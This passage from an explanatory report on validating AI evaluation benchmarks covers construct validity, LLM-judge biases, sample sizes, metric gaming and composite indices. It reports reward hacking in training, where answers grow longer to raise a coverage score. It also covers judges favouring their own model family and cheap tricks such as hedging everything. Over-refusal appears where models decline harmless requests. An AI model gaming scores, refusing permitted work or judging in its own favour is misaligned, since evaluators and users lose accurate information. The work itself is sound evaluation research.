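- Any language models that wrote, filtered or labelled the reference, and whether the same models also took the test. DeepSeek V3 did both in the test based on Cochrane reviews.
- Whether the reference labels are online, where a system with web search could find them.
- The scores under a second plausible reference, with no overall winner if two systems change places.

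## Validating the measures and guarding against gaming

Even with all of this disclosed, a benchmark can measure something other than what its name suggests. One item in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

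### What would count as evidence

Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. As evidence of this, a system should get nearly the same score on a fresh set of similar questions, and different judges should grade the same answer alike. The score should also agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and be distinct from measures of different things (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats convergent and discriminant validity as the core of construct validity. Measures meant to protect readers also need evidence linking their scores to what readers come to believe.

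Researchers often check only one aspect of validity, if any. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which researchers used language models as measuring instruments. They reported no validation for eight of the tasks, and checked only one aspect of validity for 28 of the other 42.

The table shows what the studies discussed so far provide for each of the four measures.

| Measure | Repeatable | Judges agree | Agrees with similar measures | Separate from different ones | Linked to readers' beliefs |
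|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Varies with the question set | Not needed when answers are known | Partly: stated and token confidence can differ | Yes, from accuracy | Not shown for stated numbers |
| False certainty rate | Not shown | Moderately, on how certain a text sounds | No: its versions can reverse a ranking | Partly, from one-sidedness | Yes, for hedges |
| Contested-claim preservation | Not shown | Mostly, on simple labels | Not shown | Yes, from factual support | Not shown |
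| Stakeholder omission | Varies with the subject | Uncertain for LLM judges | Not shown | Partly, from political neutrality | Only for the people represented |

Even calibration has gaps, although its formulas are settled. The last column matters most for the purpose of these measures, and it would be fairly easy to fill. For example, an experimenter could show half the participants an answer that preserves the Catalan dispute and the other half an answer that presents one side as settled, then ask everyone how much researchers agree. If both groups gave the same replies, a better preservation score would be of little use to readers.

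Weak agreement between two measures doesn't always mean one is bad. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently. They point out that a concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't rise and fall together. The same could be true of false certainty, since a system may be careful about disputed claims but not about those with thin evidence.

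### Changing one thing at a time

An evaluator can test a measure by editing an answer in one known way and checking that only the score meant to detect that edit changes. Suppose an answer about rent control contains five unsettled claims and states one of them without qualification. It presents three of the four disputes in the reference and covers four of the five positions.

| Edit | Flat share of unsettled claims | Disputes preserved | Presented disputes that are real | Positions omitted |
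|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 75% | 100% | 20% |
| Delete the view of people looking for a home | 20% | 75% | 100% | 40% |
| Remove "likely" from the San Francisco estimate | 40% | 75% | 100% | 20% |
| Add an invented dispute about a settled claim | 20% | 75% | 75% | 20% |
| Reword everything with the same meaning | 20% | 75% | 100% | 20% |

A single edit can change more than one score. Deleting "one team found" from the Catalan claim would remove both the attribution and the dispute, so two scores should change. Deleting a whole sentence also shortens the answer, which changes any rate calculated over all claims. Replacing the sentence with a neutral one avoids this. To test the calibration measure, the evaluator can raise every stated 70% to 90% and leave the answers alone. Calibration error should then change, while accuracy stays the same.

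The evaluator can also pad the answer with sentences that add no claims, or reorder the positions it presents. Neither edit should change any score. If one does, the scorer is responding to length or order.

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, built a test set on this principle. Annotators marked the main arguments in 50 opinionated political documents, and a language model rewrote them as short key points. The researchers then assembled 370 article-summary pairs from known mixtures of real key points, points from the other political side, and points with their meaning reversed. Because they had built the summaries, they knew the correct scores for coverage and for faithfulness (the share of included points that belong there), which is the same measure as validity.

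They then ran existing automatic metrics on the summaries. The win rate below is how often a metric scored the better of two summaries of the same article higher. Chance would give 50%.

| Metric | Intended to measure | Correlation with the correct score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Coverage | 0.71 | 74% |
| BERTScore (recall) | Coverage | 0.53 | 82% |
| ROUGE-L (recall) | Coverage | 0.47 | 78% |
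| BLEURT | Coverage | 0.09 | 53% |
| LLM judge | Faithfulness | 0.71 | 54% |
| AlignScore | Faithfulness | 0.65 | 77% |
| UniEval | Faithfulness | 0.63 | 77% |
| MiniCheck | Faithfulness | 0.58 | 75% |
| SummaC | Faithfulness | −0.02 | 32% |

Ri and colleagues chose the LLM judge to measure coverage and AlignScore, a trained consistency checker, to measure faithfulness. Two established metrics, BLEURT and SummaC, failed. The LLM judge for faithfulness had the highest correlation but barely beat chance at picking the better of two summaries. A developer comparing two systems needs a metric that can make that choice.

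They also conclude that metrics for coverage don't capture faithfulness, and vice versa. The win rates support this, but the correlations support it less clearly. The coverage judge's scores correlated at 0.39 with faithfulness, and the faithfulness judge's at 0.46 with coverage. Some overlap is unavoidable because adding another real key point to a summary raises both correct scores. A stricter test would hold one score fixed while varying the other.

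Choosing the key points involves judgement. Two annotators who read the same document overlapped on about two thirds of the passages they marked, compared with 24% for random marking.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

Poole-Dayan and colleagues wanted a cheaper substitute for the human raters in OvertonBench. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's statement and ratings of other answers, and asked it to predict how the participant would rate a new answer. They report that the resulting model scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human ones.

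The 0.88 figure isn't good evidence that the judge could replace people. Each run replaced the human ratings of only one model with predictions, then recalculated the scores of all eight. The other seven models kept their human ratings, so the ranking couldn't change very much. The rank correlation between the paper's eight predicted scores and the eight human scores is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge overrated by 0.10, came seventh with people and first with the judge. The human ranking is noisy, since most of the models didn't differ reliably, so 0.26 doesn't prove that the judge is useless.

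The judge was off by an average of 0.66 points on single ratings on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's ratings of the other answers. The researchers ran the judge on only 15 of the 60 questions. They recommend using it to narrow down candidate models before a human study, which is sensible if the evaluator doesn't discard too many.

AI judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank an answer got from its own model with the average rank it got from the other seven. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22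 places out of eight, and the bias persisted without a grading rubric. Hiding names therefore does not remove the bias, and revealing them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places.

Judges' preference for their own answers extends to answers from other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four older open-weight families compared pairs of answers that never included their own output. Each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in the others. The gap remained after controls for quality, including human verdicts.

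An evaluator can easily mismeasure a judge's bias toward its own model family. Awuni and colleagues first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, and Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) while Yi looked fair. The difference arose because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. When they compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of 7.6 points. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity, because text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token.

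The order of the answers was a bigger problem. The judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. Choosing at random would reverse the verdict only half the time, so the judges were following position. Averaging the two orders removes the pure position effect, but it turns every reversed verdict into a tie. Ansari and colleagues cite another experiment in which long answers still got high scores after researchers had matched them with unrelated questions. This is a serious weakness in a measure of coverage, since longer answers tend to cover more positions anyway.

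Human agreement sets a limit on how well anyone can check a judge. The two annotators whom Awuni and colleagues retained gave the same verdict on 66.5% of items, a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some of their disagreements may not be errors. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that a rating task, such as judging factuality or helpfulness, can have several correct answers, depending on how the rater reads the instructions. Whether "although one study questions this" preserves a dispute also depends on that reading. An evaluator could let raters mark every label they would accept, then count the judge as wrong only when it picks a label that nobody accepts.

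A shared judge can also create false agreement between measures. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Two tests that both used an LLM judge tended to rank models similarly, and once the analysis accounted for this, sharing a subject no longer predicted similar rankings. If a single judge scores false certainty, preservation and omission, and the three scores rise together, the systems may have improved in all three ways, or the judge may just give higher scores to their style. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose reporting the judge's bias as a separate measure. At a minimum, an evaluator should use judges from several model families and exclude those related to the system under test.

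### Sampling error

If 8 of a system's 100 claims are flat and false, the standard error of that 8% rate is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 100), or 2.7 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±5 points. Systems A and B in the earlier example had rates of 8% and 6% on 100 claims each, a difference far too small to show which system is better.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 8% and 6%, an evaluator needs this many claims from each system:

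(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,550

The formula assumes independent claims, but errors within one answer tend to be correlated. If each answer has *m* claims and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the evaluator has to multiply the required number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, which raises the requirement to about 4,800 claims, or 480 answers.

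Rates with small denominators are much less precise. System A stated 8 of its 10 errors flatly, and that 80% has a margin of error of roughly ±25 points. A summary that preserves 5 of 10 disputes has a margin of about ±31 points. A benchmark with ten disputes per subject therefore needs many subjects before its preservation scores are informative.

Giving every system the same questions makes differences between them easier to detect, because a hard question usually lowers all their scores and the evaluator can compare results question by question. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 119 pairs of results, each from two systems answering the same question, would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in their scores.

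Scoring more claims doesn't correct a judge's bias. Suppose 8% of the claims from each of two systems are flat false claims, and the judge catches 90% of these. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other claims from one system, but only 2% from the other, which belongs to the same model family as the judge. The measured rates are then 11.8% and 9.0%. With 100 claims, a careful reader would attribute that gap to chance, but with 10,000 it would look like a firm result.

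### Tricks and the measures that expose them

Each measure has a cheap way to a good score, and a second measure usually catches it.

| Trick | Score it improves | Paired measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Give every claim the system's overall accuracy as its confidence | Calibration error | Resolution or AUROC |
| Hedge every claim | False certainty rate | Hedged share of settled claims |
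| Report a disagreement about everything | Contested-claim preservation | Share of presented disputes that are real |
| List every view imaginable | Stakeholder omission | Validity, and the number of distinct views |
| Name groups without their reasons | Stakeholder omission, if names are enough | Share of covered positions with a reason |

For example, an answer that lists 20 positions, including all five in the reference, has 0% omission but a validity of only 25%. If the scorer counts names, an answer that names all five groups but explains the position of only one also has 0% omission, even though it gives reasons for only 20% of the positions.

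AI safety testing already has a similar pair of measures. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, so a model that declines everything scores well. Researchers then built over-refusal benchmarks, which contain harmless requests that look dangerous. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better on one type of benchmark tended to score worse on the other, and that this pairing, more than any other, needed separate traits to explain the scores. If false certainty and needless hedging behave the same way, a leaderboard that measured only false certainty would mostly promote systems that hedge too much.

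Pairing doesn't stop a developer from training on the test questions. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who test language-model systems for harms such as stereotyping. Half were uncomfortable using any public benchmark because they couldn't tell whether a model had already trained on it. A private question set reduces that risk, but outsiders can't inspect its references, which is a problem when the references concern disputes. One compromise is to publish the rules and a sample of items, and to retire some of the private items each year so outsiders can inspect them.

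### Training a model on the score

If a measure is sound, training a model to score well on it should produce answers that are better by other standards too. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) tried this with viewpoint coverage in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They trained small models to answer with a list of perspectives followed by a summary. The main reward was the share of reference perspectives that the list matched. A smaller reward went to lists whose perspectives differed from one another, and a third reward went to correct formatting.

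Without the reward for distinct perspectives, the answers kept getting longer during training. Fu and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Adding the reward stopped the growth, but its weight mattered. The table shows the results on questions with five reference views.

| Weight of coverage to distinctness | Coverage score | Distinct perspectives |
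|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 53.9 | 91.4% |
| 5 to 1 | 54.6 | 97.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 98.5% |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 99.0% |

With weights of five to one, the paired measure did not reduce coverage. With equal weights, it reduced coverage by about a fifth and barely increased variety. The quality of the scorer also mattered. When Fu and colleagues removed the rule that prevents several generated views from matching the same reference view, the trained model's coverage score fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

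They also tried the trained models on an adapted version of OvertonBench, which played no part in the training.

| Model | Score on the researchers' own test | Score on adapted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, told to give many views | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to give many views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give many views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

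Training raised both models' scores by more than 70% on the researchers' own test, but by only 10% and 27% on the outside one. GPT-5.4, which did not have this training, scored below both trained models on the first test but above them on the second. Some of the gain therefore carried over to new questions, but much of it was specific to the kind of reference used in training. A language model generated those reference views, and people then reviewed them. Another language model stood in for the human raters on the outside test, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would feel better represented.

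Ri and colleagues had a model write several summaries of one political side's arguments, scored them automatically for coverage and faithfulness, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Human annotators then compared the summaries with the sources. The average number of key points included rose from 1.34 to 1.72, the number omitted fell from 3.06 to 2.50, and the number with no support in the source fell from 0.77 to 0.62. These gains are modest, but coverage didn't improve at the expense of faithfulness. The researchers rightly tested the coverage metric on summaries with known scores before training on it.

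### Conflicts between measures and the single index

Some conflicts between measures come from a careless formula. If a clarity score penalises every hedge, the claim "the cap may have reduced supply" loses marks for clarity, but removing "may" makes it count as false certainty. An evaluator can fix that by penalising hedges only on settled claims. A better formula can't remove other conflicts. For example, a 150-word answer can't explain six positions and also describe the evidence on each dispute. Covering more viewpoints may also make an answer seem less neutral, as the small comparison by Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggested.

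A single index settles such conflicts in advance. It gives journalists and buyers one number to use, and a vendor can't advertise only its best score. The prototype *epistemic-bench* takes an unweighted average of seven measures. Six match the tests that Forethought proposed, and the seventh checks consistency when a question is reworded. The scores on its site are demonstration data, not results for real models. Its maintainers also publish each measure separately and caution that an average can hide a weakness.

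An invented example shows how:

| System | Calibration | False certainty | Preservation | Omission | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 76 | 69 | 30 |
| Y | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. X does best on the average, although it leaves out most of the people affected. Y does best on the geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores, and on the lowest score. The evaluator can't choose between these summary measures from the data alone, because the choice depends on how far good calibration can make up for leaving out people who are affected.

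Equal weights also favor some qualities over others. Three of the seven measures in *epistemic-bench* test whether an answer stays the same when the user's opinion, the company named or the wording changes, so resistance to irrelevant cues makes up three sevenths of the index. Coverage of key points is half of one measure, thoroughness, so it makes up one fourteenth, and preserving disputes has no weight. Splitting thoroughness into two measures would change every system's total even if the answers stayed the same.

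Averaging also carries the faults of the individual measures into the overall score. The calibration measure in *epistemic-bench* uses 30 questions. If a perfectly calibrated model gave about 70% confidence throughout and the evaluator sorted its answers into five groups of six, chance alone would lower its score by about 15 points out of 100. The two measures that rely on an LLM judge must first pass an agreement check, which is good practice, but the threshold is 0.60 (kappa for one, correlation for the other). A judge with a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation in human scores. As *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues, aggregation alone doesn't make a benchmark valid. The evaluator still has to predict which measures should rise together and check whether they do.

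For most purposes, separate scores with a minimum standard for each are safer than an average. A medical service might require that no more than 5% of unsettled claims be stated flatly, then choose the system with the least needless hedging among those that pass. A council summarising public comments might set its strictest limit on omission. A practitioner interviewed by Harvey and colleagues complained that after running a benchmark "you end up with a number" and must then decide when it becomes a problem. Buyers who set the minimums before seeing the scores have to make that decision early, and will find it harder to adjust the standard to suit a system they already prefer.
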